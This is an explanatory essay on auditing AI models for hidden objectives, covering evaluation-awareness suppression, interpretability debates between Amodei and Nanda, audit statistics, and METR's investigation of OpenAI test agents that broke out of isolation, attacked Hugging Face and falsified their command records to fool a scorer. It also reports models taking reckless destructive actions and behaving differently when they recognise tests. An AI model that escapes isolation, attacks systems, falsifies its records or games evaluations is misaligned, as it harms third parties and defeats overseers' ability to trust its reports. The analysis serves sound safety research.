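Anthropic repeated its automated audits of Opus 4.6, and its tests for agent misconduct, deception and flattery, while suppressing the model's evaluation awareness. It also repeated a test of biology knowledge, which can help show whether the suppression simply damaged the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that evaluation awareness was not yet distorting the results much, but he expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

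The Sonnet 5 finding resembles the near-perfect recognition of hospitals in the pneumonia study. Activity that differs between tests and real conversations need not influence what the model does. The experiments on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tested for such an influence by changing the activity and observing the behaviour.

A modest increase under suppression could still conceal a large problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests. It misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and in 5 per cent of those it does not, so the measured rate is

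$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 1.8\%$$

If suppression removes the recognition in half of the cases where it occurred, the rate rises to 3.4 per cent. In real use it would be 5 per cent, nearly three times the original figure. But suppression can also overstate the problem, because disturbing the network may cause misbehaviour unrelated to tests. Suppressing random directions of the same size would help separate the two effects.

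Anthropic also used internal features to monitor Mythos Preview's training. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the card, an automated system tracked features for deception, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and distress in samples of training transcripts. Its designers chose these concepts beforehand, so the system searched for problems they already suspected. It could still lead people to a transcript they would never have read, much as SpRAy led them to a group of pictures. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the notes, states that Anthropic identified "causally important" features by gradient attribution. Heatmaps are produced by the same kind of calculation, which can help select features for an intervention but can't replace the intervention itself.

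The Mythos 5 finding is harder to assess. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic reports that internal analyses indicate it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Active features for wrongdoing would support this, but they might also respond to any text about breaking rules, including text from a model that is trying not to break them. Even if the model was aware, awareness is not an objective and doesn't explain why the model went ahead.

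These results show that internal tools can test a specific worry, and that for evaluation awareness the test sometimes reveals behaviour that ordinary testing misses. None of them reveals an aim that nobody had thought of. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another Anthropic card, argues that the company underestimates evaluation awareness and relies too heavily on evaluators from the same family of models, whose agreement may come from shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe.

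### What drove the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The attack was a real event that raised the question of the agents' motive. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

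The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes OpenAI's early explanation, which was that the agents were trying to get the answers. METR, which evaluates AI models, then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

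Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI model sorted their stated reasons, and an agent could have several:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
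| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost every agent expressed both main motives, so these counts barely separate the two explanations. A model then sorted the agents by main motive, placing about 60 per cent under the scorer and 30 per cent under solutions or other agents' records. If it wrongly placed 15 of the 100 agents under the scorer, the correct totals would be about equal. METR did not check the classifications in detail and says the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

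The agents' earlier actions are better evidence. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. They held these flags back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not switched on such a check. The agents also put great effort into faking their records, and at least 96 transcripts contain commands whose recorded form or output an agent had falsified. This fits a worry about the scorer much better than a search for answers.

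But the investigators ran no intervention. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and the investigators could not query it. With access, they could have rerun the agents with one change to the instructions, such as a statement that the scorer checks only the flag. If worry about the scorer drove the attack, far fewer agents should join it after that change. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the report criticised the lack of such experiments, the narrow scope and OpenAI's power to redact the text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

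Reading the transcripts revealed that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, for example by shutting down the program they were supposed to break into. The first explanation left this out, and an investigator who assumed that each agent sought only its own passing score would not have predicted it. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behavior.

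The motives were unusually easy to read, however, because the agents wrote them down and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though they tried to falsify their actions. Motives would be much harder to identify in a model that also concealed its aims in its reasoning. The investigators also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5 per cent of the agents, to analyse transcripts that were too long for three people to read. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol was itself being deceptive.

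### Amodei's case and Nanda's reply

Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would very probably detect a wide range of faults in an advanced model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He argues that behaviour alone can't rule out such faults, because a deceptive model would behave reassuringly. As evidence of rapid progress, he notes that researchers had recently learned to identify millions of features and trace some of the steps between them, and that teams in an auditing exercise had found a planted fault, some with help from interpretability tools. He would "bet strongly" on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He thinks partial progress is also useful, because each advance lets developers find more faults.

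One reader offered a further argument in the LessWrong discussion of Nanda's essay, described below. Companies train their chatbots to seem friendly much more intensively than researchers train the models in auditing games. Questioning may therefore work less well on real products than on planted cases, while internal activity remains comparatively reliable evidence. If so, internal tools are more useful for auditing real products than results from the games suggest.

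Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that people who distrust behavioural tests don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons, and the tools that separate the concepts make errors. The most serious difficulty is showing that a model is not deceptive. An auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough.

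Nanda still recommends combining imperfect methods, including internal ones, because their errors may differ. Researchers can also strengthen behavioural tests, for instance by editing a model's chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested. Nanda is uncertain about his forecast, partly because future AI systems might do the research. He once held the view he criticises, and he edited the essay after noticing that Amodei had not claimed interpretability was the *only* reliable route.

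Some readers of the essay argued for a lower standard of proof. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they address. A third argued that a model close to being aligned will either help its developers improve it or secretly resist, so a rough measure of whether deception is high and rising would be enough. But such a measure could also read low because it fails to detect the deception, so a negative result would still be ambiguous.

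*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier critique, goes further, claiming that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. The results of Karvonen and colleagues on natural behaviours support this view. The evaluation-awareness experiments count against it, because asking a model to forget that it is being tested is not a promising substitute for suppressing its representation of being tested.

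Nanda has moved further from the ambition to understand whole models. Robert Wiblin, introducing a later 80,000 Hours interview with him, summarised his view as the field's most ambitious vision being "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a convert to *probes*, simple classifiers trained to recognise a concept in a network's activity. By December 2025, when he gave the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his team was concentrating on problems where it could measure success on existing models. He cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

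A probe needs labelled examples of the concept it detects, so somebody must have thought of that concept first. Nanda's change of direction is therefore a move towards testing for suspected problems. He and Amodei hardly disagree about using internal tools that way. They differ over the general check-up, which is valuable only if it catches most of a model's problems. Published results do not suggest that Anthropic is close to its 2027 goal, since the tools in AuditBench gave little help with the hardest models. The company may have better tools that it has not described.

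### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose 100 models await an audit and 10 of them have a hidden objective. These numbers are invented, and the audit is assumed never to raise a false alarm. If it catches 60 per cent of hidden objectives, it finds 6 and misses 4. The other 94 models have a clean result, and 4 of those 94, or 4.3 per cent, have a hidden objective. If the audit catches only 20 per cent, it misses 8 among 98 clean results, or 8.2 per cent. In general, with a prior probability $p$ and a catch rate $s$, a clean audit leaves

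$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

| Catch rate | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A positive result changes the probability that a model is harmful much more than a clean one does. If the audit never raises false alarms, a positive result raises that probability from 10 per cent to 100. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models and catches 60 per cent of harmful ones, a positive result raises the probability to 57 per cent, and a clean one lowers it to about 4.5. A positive result also gives the auditor a specific hypothesis to test, which a clean one does not. She knows which behaviour to provoke or which feature to suppress, and can try to confirm the finding as Pfungst did with the horse.

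This is why the shortcut cases can be impressive and still offer little reassurance. Each shows only that a method sometimes finds something. Clearing a model requires a method that seldom fails, and we can't estimate how often a method fails from a collection of its successes.

Combining methods helps if they miss different things. Two audits that each catch 60 per cent of hidden objectives, with independent errors, together miss 16 per cent, and after two clean results the probability that a model has a hidden objective is 1.7 per cent. If both audits miss the same models, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 4.3 per cent. Nanda's case for a mixture of methods therefore depends on the methods missing different things. Using one language model to audit another from the same family makes shared errors more likely.

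### Why a catch rate may not carry over

Auditing games could supply the catch rate, but a developer can't simply apply it to a new model, partly because ordinary testing exposes the easy hidden objectives before the audit and the developer trains them away. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an audit catches every easy objective and 20 per cent of the hard ones. In a game that plants equal numbers of both, it catches 60 per cent. If a tenth of the models that reach a real audit still have a hidden objective, and all of those objectives are hard, the same audit catches only 20 per cent. After a clean result, the chance that a model has a hidden objective is then 8.2 per cent, not the 4.3 per cent implied by the game's catch rate.

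People who plant objectives choose ones they can describe, so an auditor has a fair chance of thinking of the same ones. An objective that arose in ordinary training might have no familiar name. It might even be a collection of habits that resembles one aim in tests and another in use. An audit that scores success by matching a written description doesn't measure how often auditors would recognise such an objective.

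Models with planted objectives also react to tests in a limited way, because their makers trained them to deny the objective under particular kinds of questioning. A model that recognises tests in general might behave well even under questioning it was never prepared for. Developers could estimate the effect of this recognition by running an auditing game twice, once normally and once with the model's representations of being tested suppressed. A large difference between the catch rates would be a reason to distrust the rate from the normal run.

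Most planted objectives come from a short round of training, so an objective that arises over a long training might be easier to detect, because its wider effects would give auditors more behaviour to notice. How questioning compares with internal tools on real models is also uncertain. If companies' efforts to make chatbots agreeable affect outputs more than internal activity, questioning will lose more of its effectiveness on real models than internal tools will. But planted secrets seem to stand out in a network's activity because they are foreign to the conversation, which would favour internal tools in auditing games. Nobody has measured either effect on an objective that arose without being planted, so there is no reliable way yet to correct a game's catch rate for real models.
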